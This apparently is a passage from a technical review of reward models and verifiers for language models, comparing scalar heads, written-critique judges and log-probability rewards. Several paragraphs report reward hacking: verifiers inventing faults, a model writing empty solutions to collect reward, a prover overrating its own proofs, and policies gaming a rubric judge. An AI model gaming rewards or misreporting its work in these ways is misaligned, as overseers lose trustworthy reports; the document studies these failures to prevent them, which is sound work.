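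The bare Yes/No verifier was about as good as the scalar head or slightly better, so most of the advantage over the scalar head comes from the written reasoning. Even the slight edge may not come from the verdict token, since the Yes/No verifier had also trained on correct solutions and the scalar head had not. The two formats were also more alike than usual, because this scalar head read the logit of a specially reserved token. With up to 32 labelled solutions for each of about 7,200 problems, there was little room for asking in words to reduce the need for labels.

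Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects more cleanly in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They asked one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to mark every step of a solution as valid or invalid and then judge the final answer. One version reasoned in writing first, and the other gave its marks straight away. Both answered in words, so only the reasoning differed. They tested the model on ProcessBench, where it had to find the first wrong step or say that there was none. Before any further training, the model scored 63.8 out of 100 with reasoning and 47.5 without it.

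Fan and colleagues then trained both versions by reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct judgment of the final answer. The reasoning version gained 13.9 points on ProcessBench, and the bare version gained 0.7. Part of this difference is specific to reinforcement learning, which samples several outputs for each case and reinforces the better ones. The bare version produced almost the same output every time, so there were few better outputs to reinforce. Ordinary training on labelled verdicts doesn't need varied outputs. But the lack of variety can't explain the 16.3-point gap that existed before any training.

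### Checking each step with few labels

A verifier that marks every step is called a process verifier, or process reward model. It needs labels for each step, which are expensive to get from people. An automatic alternative is to have a model complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, automatic labels can still be worse than human ones. Fan and colleagues point out that a step can be wrong even if a correct answer is reachable from it.

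Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, needed far fewer labels. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, check solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people have labelled each step. They kept 1,000 critiques that matched the human labels on every step, about 8,000 labels in all. On ProcessBench, a model with 14 billion weights trained on these critiques scored up to 8 points higher than scalar-head verifiers trained on roughly a hundred times as many labels. It also beat a scalar head trained on all 712,000 labels at selecting answers to physics questions (by 8 points) and programming tasks (by 4.5), although both had trained only on maths.

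The comparison gives the generative verifier a slight advantage, because a larger model wrote its critiques and may have passed on more information than the labels contain. Before training, the reasoning models often repeated themselves, solved the problem instead of checking the solution, or never gave a readable verdict. Rewording the instructions by a few words could change the score by 3 to 4 points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, gained more than 70 points from the 1,000 critiques, which can hardly have taught it that much mathematics. The labels therefore served a different purpose here, more likely teaching the model to finish a check and state the result using mathematics it already knew.

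Fan and colleagues' results suggest the same. After training on 3,200 solutions, labelled only as right or wrong overall, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 77.7 on ProcessBench. Two methods that turn the same kind of label into step scores without written reasoning reached 45.3 and 41.5 from the same base model, even with 197,000 labelled solutions. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct already scored higher than both before this training, reaching 63.8 with prompting alone.

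A version of the model built for long reasoning reached 85.2 after the same training, ahead of prompted GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) but behind o1-mini (87.9). Training helped much less when the verifier had to choose among eight complete solutions. The reasoning model's choices were right 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after, while perfect choices would have reached 78.1%.

Written reasoning also has weaknesses. Khalifa and colleagues found that once a verifier marks one step as wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps as wrong. Its scores also cluster near 0 and 1, because the model usually assigns its verdict a very high probability after writing out the reasoning for it.

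### Verifiers inside reinforcement learning

A verifier can also supply the reward while a policy trains. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with exam questions from 48 subjects, including law, psychology and economics. Simple matching rules can check short numerical answers, but only 45.4% of the questions in the paper's mixed-subject data had such answers. The verifier reads the question, an expert's reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and then predicts "1" or "0". The reward is essentially the probability of "1".

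This verifier writes no reasoning and doesn't seem to need any, because it only has to tell whether two texts give the same answer. Two models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, agreed almost perfectly on such verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Su and colleagues note that judging without a reference answer is much harder, since it amounts to finding the first mistake. Zhang's and Fan's verifiers had no reference answer, and writing out their reasoning helped them.

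A proof has no final answer to compare. For Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, mathematicians therefore graded proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier wrote a list of faults and then a grade s′. If the expert's grade was s, its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|.

This has a loophole, because a verifier can give a flawed proof the right grade, invent the faults it cites and still earn the full reward. Carol's critique had the same problem on a small scale. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole by having experts grade the critiques too, training a second verifier on those grades and multiplying its score into the first verifier's reward.

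The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. So we can't tell from the accuracy of a verifier's grades whether its reasons are real. The 0.96 may be somewhat too high, since the second verifier provided both the reward and the quality scores.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When this model graded its own proofs, it tended to mark them correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws, so they also rewarded it for honest self-assessment. With a large amount of search, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' labels. The system sampled many critiques of each proof, sampled further responses to check the alleged faults, and gave the proof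 the lowest grade from any critique whose faults were confirmed.

A single model can also learn to solve and verify at the same time. In *V₁* (2026), the model compares pairs of its own solutions and earns a reward when its scores match their known correctness. This training also made the model better at solving problems unaided. But if both solutions in a pair are wrong, the model can earn the verifier's reward by writing empty solutions and correctly marking them as wrong. Known answers alone don't prevent this, so a developer also has to choose the training pairs so that the model gains nothing by doing it.

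### What the critiques cost

On MATH, Zhang and colleagues' critique-writing verifier needed only 5 solutions to match the scalar head with 32. But each of those solutions came with 32 critiques. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure the total cost of S solutions with V critiques each as

C = S·(1 + λV),

where λ is now the length of a critique relative to a solution. It was 2 for their trained verifiers. At that ratio, 5 solutions with 32 critiques each cost as much as 325 solutions. The scalar head costs little more than the 32 it has to score.

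Singhi and colleagues compared written critiques with majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH benchmark, the critiques needed 8 times the compute to match voting, and 128 times to beat its best result by 3.8%. The critiques helped most on the hardest problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%.

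Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, again included a scalar head in the comparison, using a verifier with 1.5 billion weights against a generative one with 32 billion. Given 32 solutions to each problem from the 2025 AIME, a high-school competition, the scalar verifier chose the right answer 60.8% of the time. Voting was right 66.6% of the time, and combining votes with scores raised this to 69.1%. Scoring 32 solutions took 1.66 seconds, whereas checking each of them twice in writing took 57 minutes. At equal running time, the combination beat written critiques by up to 15.3 percentage points. The critiques did better only when the time allowed exceeded about 22 minutes per problem.

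*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (November 2026) also found little difference between step-by-step verification and agreement among sampled solutions. Its verifier, which may decline to answer, wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem, roughly as many as eight complete solutions. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it accepted were correct (88%). When an answer was accepted only if eight sampled solutions all agreed, 29 of 35 were correct (83%). The difference is less than two answers in 35.

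For problems with short answers, written critiques are therefore often a poor use of compute. This doesn't apply to open-ended replies, because majority voting needs answers that match exactly, and no two replies to the woman with the dull manuscript will match. A developer choosing among 32 such replies needs some kind of judge.

### What a known answer catches, and what it misses

When a language model writes the critiques used to train a verifier, its pretraining prior influences them. For example, a model that tends to trust confident-sounding arithmetic will approve some wrong solutions, but the developer knows the answers and can discard those critiques before the verifier trains on them. Correctness is therefore the favourable case for judging in words, because the prior supplies the mathematical knowledge and checking against known answers removes many of its mistakes.

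The filter only catches mistakes that change the verdict. Suppose 40% of critiques are sound and the other 60% reach their verdicts at random. Half of the random ones pass, so only 57% of the remaining critiques are sound. If a critique must instead match the labels on eight separate steps, a random one passes once in 256 times, and more than 99% of the remaining critiques are sound. Real mistakes are less random than this, so the true figure will be lower. But Khalifa and colleagues found that a verifier trained on 65,000 critiques filtered by step labels was substantially better than one trained on 128,000 filtered by the final verdict alone.

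Fan and colleagues relied on final verdicts alone and still got good step marks. They derive a lower bound that shows when this should work:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side measures how much the written reasoning reveals about which steps are valid. H stands for uncertainty, D for whether the answer is correct, R for what the model represents before it writes anything, and Y for which steps are valid. H(error) is small when the final verdicts are accurate. In mathematics, H(D | Y, R) is also small, because knowing which steps are valid nearly settles whether the answer is correct. On hard problems, H(D | R) is large, because the model's initial representation leaves it uncertain whether the answer is correct. A model that judges the answer well must then have written something informative about which steps are valid.

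The guarantee fails when a shortcut is available or when the steps don't determine the outcome. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging final answers, but its judgments of individual steps peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognize wrong solutions without finding the mistake. Training also helped less on tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, with average gains of 2.5 to 5.4 points. An attempt at such a task can fail because the model left out something necessary, even if no step was wrong.

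Value judgments are at a disadvantage on each of these points. For the dull novel, the developer has a label showing that an annotator preferred the honest reply, A. She can keep the critiques that also choose A, as developers of preference judges do, but she has no worked solution showing why A is better. A critique that chooses A because it sounds more polite passes this filter as easily as one that points out that the friend has a week left to revise. If A's tone is enough to predict the label, the judge can match it without considering the friend. Even a complete list of sound reasons would not settle the verdict, because people weigh reasons differently.

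Expert review of the critiques would help with part of this. An expert can notice that a critique misquotes reply B or gets the deadline wrong, much as a mathematician can notice an invented fault. But she can't say that a critique gives too much weight to kindness without relying on her own view of kindness, which the annotators may not share.

When there is no answer key, developers sometimes rely on agreement among a model's samples. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains process verifiers on maths without known answers. Some versions sample 16 checks of each solution and select one based on what most of them conclude. This removes errors that occur in only a few checks, but not a bias that all 16 share because they come from the same model. A value bias from pretraining is likely to be shared in this way.

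*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures what can happen when a policy trains against a judge that has no answer key. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response met a list of written criteria, and a reference panel judged the same responses. GPT-4o-mini's reward rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. On medical questions, the panel at first disagreed with about 39% of GPT-4o-mini's judgments that the policy had learned to meet a new criterion. That share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training. A stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. These criteria are probably easier to check than whether a reply balances honesty and kindness well.

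## Generative reward models: judging what people prefer

A developer can also train a judge to predict a verdict token when there is no answer key. In the dull novel example, she trains it to predict "A" after a prompt containing both replies, much as she would train a Yes/No verifier of maths solutions. But the label records one person's choice, and another annotator might have chosen B.

### A ranking loss with a ceiling

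Ordinary next-token training takes no account of that possibility. It pushes the probability of "A" towards 1 however debatable the pair. In GRAM, Wang and colleagues use label smoothing instead, which sets a target of 1 − ε for the chosen letter and ε for the other, with ε at 0.1:

loss = −(1 − ε) ln π(A) − ε ln π(B).

If "A" and "B" are the only options and z_A and z_B are their logits, a little algebra turns this into

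loss = −ln σ(z_A − z_B) + ε(z_A − z_B).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is also used to train scalar heads, and the second penalizes the gap between the logits. Their sum is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where π(A) is 0.9, so confidence above 90% increases the loss. This limit is the same for every pair, whether annotators would agree unanimously or split evenly.

Smoothing alone raised the accuracy of a judge with 8 billion weights only from 80.0% to 80.7% on RewardBench, a set of labelled pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. The full GRAM recipe reached 85.1%, and most of the difference comes from a stage of training that uses no preference labels.

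### Practice on unlabelled replies

In that stage the model learns to predict two replies to the same request, one after the other, with the loss −ln π(y_a, y_b | x). Wang and colleagues used 400,000 pairs from a preference dataset and hid the labels showing which reply was better. They argue that standard training teaches a language model too little about how replies relate to requests, and that seeing two replies together also prepares it to compare them.

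Practice on unlabelled pairs can replace some of the labels a reward model needs. In a test on summaries, a model trained on 5,000 labelled pairs without this practice reached 56.5% accuracy. Practice on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of general replies raised that to 71.6%. Accuracy was still 67.4% when Wang and colleagues removed everything related to summaries from the unlabelled pairs.

They also tried leaving out the labelled stage. The model no longer answered reliably with a letter, so they added a cue to the prompt that forced a choice. Its rankings were then comparable to those of the full version. GRAM's training had used no preference labels in this case, so most of the judgment must already have been present in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had itself been instruction-tuned.

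### Judges that write their own criteria

In 2024, Mahan and colleagues and Ankner and colleagues had reward models write a critique before making a preference judgment. In Ankner's design, a scalar head then takes the critique as input and outputs a number. Feng, He and colleagues write in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) that early judges that wrote critiques typically learned to do so from examples by stronger models.

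Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, rebuilt that design and found that sampling eight critiques instead of one raised its average benchmark score only from 68.5 to 68.8. The gain was small because the reward it assigned hardly changed even when the critique changed a lot, which suggests that the critiques had little influence on the reward.

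Their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its grades as text instead of using a scalar head. It first writes principles for the case, then critiques each reply against them and grades each one from 1 to 10. For the novel, the principles might be candour and whether the advice helps before the deadline. Leaving out the principles lowered its average from 69.9 to 67.5.

An earlier experiment suggests that the choice of principles matters. Gemma-2-27B, the base model, judged 59.1% of a set of difficult chat pairs correctly without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep only those that had led GPT-4o to the labelled answer. This filter used the labels of the test pairs, so the last figure indicates how much well-chosen principles could add, but a judge might not find such principles unaided.

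Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM in two steps. They first had language models write many judgments and kept those that gave the highest grade to the reply labelled best. For some of the judgments they put the right answer in the prompt, but the critiques then sometimes gave that answer without reasoning towards it. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the reply labelled best got the highest grade and −1 when it didn't. The labels are therefore used only to check the ranking, so a judge can get the full reward by applying principles that none of the annotators held, as long as those principles lead to the same winner.

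At test time, DeepSeek-GRM can write several sets of principles and add up the resulting grades. Its average benchmark score rose from 67.9 with one sample to 71.0 with 32. It reached 72.8 when a second reward model, a scalar head on the same 27-billion-parameter base model, filtered out the half of the samples it rated lowest.

In *GRAM-R²*, a successor to GRAM from the same group, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) instead get the written reasons from a separate model, which they train to justify the label on a given pair. This model learns from about 40,000 examples with existing reasons, then writes reasons for a million labelled pairs that have none. They train the judge on these pairs and reasons. The judge then labels new pairs itself, in three rounds of 500,000, and the other model supplies the reasons.

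This produces a lot of reasoning with little effort, but a model trained to justify whatever label it receives will also justify a wrong one. To limit this, Wang and colleagues sample several verdicts for each new pair, take the majority and discard labels the judge gives with low confidence. This removes unstable labels, but if the base model consistently favours flattery, its labels will be stable and confident, and each round will add fluent arguments for them.

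### The same labels in both formats

Three of these papers also report results for a scalar head trained on the same base model with the same or nearly the same preference data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Source and base model | Test | Scalar head | Judgment in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (GRAM), Llama 8B | New pairs from the training dataset | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| | RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 |
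| | HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| Same, Llama 3B | New pairs from the training dataset | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| | RewardBench | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| Wang and colleagues (GRAM-R²), Llama 8B | RM-Bench | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| | JudgeBench | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma 27B | RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| | RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| | PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| | PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 |

The GRAM rows show the clearest pattern. On new pairs from the dataset that supplied the labels, the scalar head agrees with the labels more often. On other datasets the generative judge does better, by about 6 points on RewardBench. (These rows use plain generative judges, without GRAM's unlabelled stage. With it, the 8B judge beat the plain scalar head on the training dataset too, at 70.4%.)

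This is roughly what we would expect if the pretraining prior fills in what the labels leave open. But agreement on the training dataset measures how well the judge has learned its annotators' preferences, while a RewardBench score measures how well it agrees with the people who built RewardBench, who weren't trying to capture those preferences. If the annotators had an unusual idea of a good reply, a judge could score higher on RewardBench by learning less from them.

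Some of the generative judge's advantage may also come from keeping the network closer to its original task of predicting text, rather than from the form of the answer. Wang and colleagues trained another scalar-head judge with an additional text-prediction loss, which has this effect. With the 8B base model, the added loss raised accuracy to 72.7% on the training dataset and 77.4% on RewardBench, closing more than half of the gap to the generative judge. With the 3B model, it lowered accuracy on both.

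In Liu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-GRM averages 69.9 against 68.6 for the scalar head, but on individual benchmarks it ranges from 11 points ahead to 7 points behind. The scalar head is better on both PPE Preference, which records what people preferred, and PPE Correctness, which has checkable answers. The PPE Correctness result is surprising because written critiques helped most on hard problems in the maths experiments. However, those verifiers were trained specifically to check maths, whereas DeepSeek-GRM is a general judge and was given the labels only as rankings.

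A judge can also keep its output layer without writing anything. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that reads a single reply and predicts a grade from 1 to 9. The reward is the average grade, weighted by the probability of each digit:

r(x, y) = Σ s·π(s | x, y), for s from 1 to 9.

Training raises the probability that a grade drawn for the preferred reply exceeds one drawn for the other. Replacing this objective with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-weight model lowered performance by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Using only the most probable digit lowered it by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because so many replies then tied. The probabilities of the less likely digits evidently carry much of the information.

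The 32-billion-weight version also outscored the 72-billion-weight one, averaging 74.2 to 73.1. The paper attributes this to the smaller base model being the better judge before training. If that is right, the choice of base model still affected the ranking after training on 130,000 preference pairs.

### Where scalar heads hold their own

Reasoning judges sometimes do worse than simpler reward models. Feng and colleagues, at Meta, trained judges to write out their reasoning and name the better reply, rewarding them for matching the human choice. These judges did substantially worse than a scalar head trained on the same data with the Bradley–Terry loss. The judges might have done worse because they hadn't practiced the required output format, so the team also tried RM-R1, a published reasoning judge that had first received supervised training. It reached 62.7% on pairs about helpfulness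 and harmlessness and 52.2% on instruction following, where guessing gives 50%. Larger versions of RM-R1 score above 80% on RM-Bench, so the result probably depends on model size and the kind of preference.

Feng and colleagues improved matters by bringing the ranking loss back. Their judge writes a critique of one reply at a time and then answers "Is this response good?". If p⁺ is the probability of "Yes" for the preferred reply, averaged over several critiques, and p⁻ the same for the other reply, the probability of the human choice is

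p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻).

This is the original Bradley–Terry formula with the probability of "Yes" as the strength. If p⁺ is 0.6 and p⁻ is 0.3, the probability that the preferred reply wins is two thirds. Training reinforces critiques of the preferred reply that make "Yes" more probable, and it gives more weight to pairs the judge gets wrong. The combination beat the scalar head and the other reasoning judges on all three of the paper's datasets.

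Scalar heads also benefit from very large preference datasets. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar-head reward models, was trained on 26 million curated pairs, compared with 40,000 to 400,000 in the GRAM experiments. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these models as strong baselines for choosing among sampled answers, and they did better than Fan's own models in most settings. Fan's models also have scalar heads, so this result is better evidence about the value of labels than about the format. Liu and colleagues compare the formats more directly. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a scalar model much larger than DeepSeek-GRM, averages 70.5, which is slightly above DeepSeek-GRM's score with one judgment per case and below its score with 32.

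Leaderboard positions can mislead. An older Skywork model scores 94.1% on RewardBench but only 56.6% on PPE Preference, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known overlap with training data. On RewardBench 2, a newer and harder successor, the best of Fan's models scores 57.0 and ranks fifth among models of its size, without training on any human preference labels.

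### Better rankings, nearly the same policy

A more accurate judge doesn't automatically produce a better policy. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a scalar head and a generative judge on the 40,500 labelled pairs of HelpSteer3, both from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The generative judge ranked replies clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They then used each one as the reward for training the same policy, a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

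The policy was tested on AlpacaEval2, in which a language model compares the policy's replies with those of an older GPT-4 model. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 27.4% of the time. Training with the scalar head raised this to 30.5%, and training with the generative judge raised it to 31.4%. Even this small difference may overstate the benefit of the generative format, because only the generative judge trained on the human-written reasons in HelpSteer3.

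To see what went wrong, one has to follow the reward through the training algorithm, called GRPO. For each request the policy samples a group of responses, here eight. The algorithm reinforces or discourages each response according to

(r − μ) / s,

where μ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. The reward r was the judge's probability that the response beats a reference response, which is the policy's own most likely answer.

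After writing out its reasoning, the judge nearly always assigns its verdict a probability close to 1. Suppose all eight responses beat the reference, four with a probability of 0.999 and four with 0.998. The average is 0.9985 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the formula gives +1 to the first four and −1 to the others. It would give the same values for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A difference in the third decimal place, which is probably noise, therefore has the same effect on the policy as a large difference in quality.

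Wang and colleagues also point out that a judge's confidence doesn't measure how much better a response is. A judge can be 99% sure that a reply with a misspelling is worse than the same reply without it, and only 60% sure that the woman should be honest with her friend, even though the second judgment matters far more. A scalar head has a version of this problem, because it also learns from choices that don't record how much better one reply was. But its scores have no upper limit, so they don't bunch up at 1.

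Leaving out the written reasoning makes the probabilities less extreme. This helped the 3B judge slightly (32.4%) but did not help an 8B judge (35.1%, against 35.8% with reasoning).

### Rewarding wins

The remedy in *RRC* is to use the judge only for comparisons. It compares the eight responses with one another, and each response earns a reward in proportion to the number it beats:

r(x, yᵢ) = α × (number of other responses that yᵢ beats), with α = 0.1.

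The judge can be inconsistent, preferring the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the fuller version, Wang and colleagues therefore ask for each comparison eight times, take the majority, and look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

Another version compares each response with eight fixed responses, called anchors, which come from a frozen reference model. Anchors drawn from the policy being trained would improve along with it, so the same response would get a lower reward as training went on. The table shows the policy's win rates on AlpacaEval2.

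| Reward | 3B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Wins among the sampled responses | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Same, with eight votes | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Wins over fixed anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Same, with eight votes | 37.5% | 41.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from counting wins. With the 8B judge, fixed anchors and voting together raise the result from 35.8% to 41.3%, and counting wins among the sampled responses accounts for 2.9 points of that gain. The 3B judge gains 5 points from this change alone. Experiments with a Qwen policy also support this finding.

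AlpacaEval2 relies on a language model's verdicts, so it can't establish on its own that people would like the new policy better. The paper also reports results on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test with right answers. Training on the 8B judge's probabilities lowered the policy's score from 55.4 to 51.4, and training with the scalar head lowered it to 52.7. Training on wins among the sampled responses, with eight votes, raised it to 57.3.

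Win counts reflect the size of differences in quality, as Wang and colleagues argue, but only roughly. A consistent judge gives the eight responses 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, so neighbours in the ranking are always one win apart, however much they differ in quality. Anchors do somewhat better, since the gap between two responses depends on how many anchors fall between them. Much of the improvement may come from spreading the rewards evenly, so that tiny differences in confidence no longer drive the training.

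Judging responses by comparison requires many critiques. Comparing eight responses with one another takes 28 comparisons, and comparing them with eight anchors takes 64. With eight votes per comparison, that makes 224 or 512 written judgments per request, whereas a scalar head needs eight passes through the network. Anchors require fewer comparisons only in groups of more than 17 responses.

Counting wins also carries the judge's preferences into the reward. If the judge favours comforting replies, the most comforting of the eight responses to the woman will win all its comparisons and earn the largest reward.

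### What "better" means without labels

GRAM's unlabelled stage does not specify which reply is better. Two other methods give a reward model that information without asking people. Both use scalar heads, so their results are about what a judge can learn from unlabelled text, whatever the judge's format.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from the observation that every standard of quality has an opposite that reverses its rankings. They therefore train a reward model, POLAR, to recognise similarity. It reads a request, a reference response and a candidate, and learns to score the candidate higher if the same language model wrote both responses:

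loss = −ln σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b)),

where a₁ and a₂ come from one model and b from another. Afterwards POLAR trains on responses that people have ranked, with the best one as the reference. In reinforcement learning, the policy earns more the closer its response comes to a reference that the developer supplies.

For POLAR, "better" means closer to the reference. With reply A as the reference, it should favour honest advice about the novel, and with reply B, it should favour flattery. The developer's values enter through her choice of reference, which is easy to inspect. It is harder to tell what makes a reply close to the reference, because two language models may differ as much in their favourite phrases or list formatting as in the advice they give, and the first stage of training rewards POLAR for detecting any of these differences.

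Dou and colleagues trained versions without this stage to measure how much it contributes. An ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings raised a policy's average on 20 benchmarks from 56.5 to 59.7. Adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding the similarity training raised it to 63.2. The version without similarity training predicted human preferences nearly as well as the full version, so it would have been hard to tell from accuracy alone that it would produce a weaker policy.

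Fan and colleagues need even less. They cut mathematical web pages into an opening and a continuation, and train a scalar head to score the true continuation above continuations from other passages in the same batch. After 11 million tokens, a Llama model with 3 billion weights had gained up to 7.7 points overall on RewardBench 2, with gains of 16.1 on maths and 5.4 on safety. The overall gain was only 0.8 points when they cut pages between sentences instead of in the middle of them. They think that mid-sentence cuts let them keep more neighbouring passages in a batch, which makes the wrong continuations harder to tell from the right one. A sentence cut in half also contains grammatical clues about how it ends.

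Here "better" means that a continuation fits the text before it. On an advice page, the true continuation would count as better whether it recommended honesty or flattery, because the alternatives come from elsewhere and don't answer the question. The training data never contain a good and a bad answer to the same request. They can teach a judge to notice relevance and coherence, which many preference labels also reward, but they can't teach it what the woman owes her friend.

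A control experiment also suggests caution about the gains in reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues trained a Llama policy with 3 billion weights on the MATH benchmark, using their Qwen-based reward model. The policy's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. When they used the same Qwen model with an untrained, randomly initialized scalar head, it rose to 39.9%. So the policy gained about 13 of the 15 points without the head learning anything from the web pages. A larger policy, which started at 42.3%, reached only 42.8% with the random head and 43.7% with the trained one.

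## Using the probability of a response as its reward

A language model can assign a probability to any reply without a question asking it to judge, new output or preference labels. If that probability measured quality well, developers would not need a separate judge. This format is closer to pretraining than any other because the model only predicts text. Some researchers argue that every pretrained model therefore already contains a general reward model. But when developers train this kind of judge on preference pairs, it can learn the wording of the good replies and miss their meaning.

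### Where the log-ratio comes from

The reward β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] follows from the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF, which has a short proof. For a request x, training maximises the average reward minus the penalty for diverging from the reference model:

Σ π(y | x)·r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x)·ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with both sums over all possible replies. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical.

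To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z(x) − β·KL(π, π*).

The policy does not affect the first term, and the second is best when π equals π*. So π* is the optimal policy, and the reward is the log-ratio plus β ln Z(x), a term that is the same for every reply to the request.

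Suppose that only replies A and B about the dull novel are possible, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The optimal policy then gives A a probability of 0.644 and B 0.356. The log-ratios are 0.477 and −0.523. Neither equals the reply's original reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference.

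Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation on this result in 2023, in a paper subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Their method still needs preference pairs, because the log-ratio is zero for every reply until training begins.

### A reward inside the logits

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that next-token prediction alone produces a general reward model, which a developer can extract from the logits without any preference data.

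The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from someone's behaviour and works out what reward they might have been pursuing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how writing text fits this framework. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is that text with the token added. The framework also needs a reward, which is the only missing part and has to come from data.

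Let Q(s, a) be the reward for adding token a plus the value of what can follow it. The value of a state is a smoothed maximum over the possible next tokens, V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)). (This sets the method's temperature to 1.) One standard method looks for the Q that maximises the total of

Q(s, a) − V(s)

over the tokens people actually wrote. If we put the model's logits in place of Q, this expression becomes the logit of the written token minus the log of the softmax's denominator, which is ln π(a | s). Pretraining maximises exactly that. The logits are therefore already a solution, and no further training is needed to find one. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) had proved a similar result for text-generation models three years earlier.

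The reward for a single token is then Q(s, a) − V(s′). Over a whole reply the values cancel, except for the one at the start:

r(x, y) = ln π(y | x) + V(x).

Since V(x) depends only on the request, the more probable of two replies to the same request gets the higher reward. Li and colleagues write that a reply that occurs frequently in the training data gets a higher reward.

The rewards for single tokens are less well defined than the total. Adding the same number to every logit after a given piece of text leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it moves reward from one token to its neighbour. Pretraining gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing the reward over another.

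### Whether the text demonstrates good values

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that the reward is a good one. Any way of writing is optimal, in this theory's sense, for some reward, such as the log of its own probabilities. The result matters for values only if the people who wrote the training text were pursuing what the developer wants, and doing so almost optimally. Li and colleagues assume this when they prove that preferences based on their reward resemble the true ones. Even then, their bound on the error grows with the length of the reply. For replies of 200 tokens, it guarantees nothing unless the model's log-probability for every token is within 0.01 of the ideal writer's.

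The assumption is doubtful for honesty between friends. Suppose the woman asks for a message to send her friend, and 70% of such messages in the training text contain false praise while the rest are honest. The reward for false praise is then higher than the reward for honesty by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The people who wrote the false praise may have been very good at getting what they wanted, which was to avoid awkwardness, but many of them would still advise someone else to be honest.

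Differences in wording can make this reward misleading even if most people write what they believe is right. Suppose 70% of messages are honest, spread evenly over 100 phrasings because honest criticism has to mention the particular book. The other 30% are split evenly among three stock compliments. Each honest message then has a probability of 0.007 and each compliment 0.1, so every compliment's log probability is about 2.7 higher than any honest message's. Taken literally, the near-optimality assumption implies that each honest message is worse than any of the compliments.

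Training on this reward also exaggerates whatever leaning the text has. If we put r = ln π_ref into the formula for the optimal policy, the result is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β at 1, this squares the probabilities, so a split of 70 to 30 between two replies becomes 84 to 16. A smaller β makes the split more extreme. Li and colleagues warn of such self-reinforcing biases and suggest correcting them with occasional feedback from people or rules.

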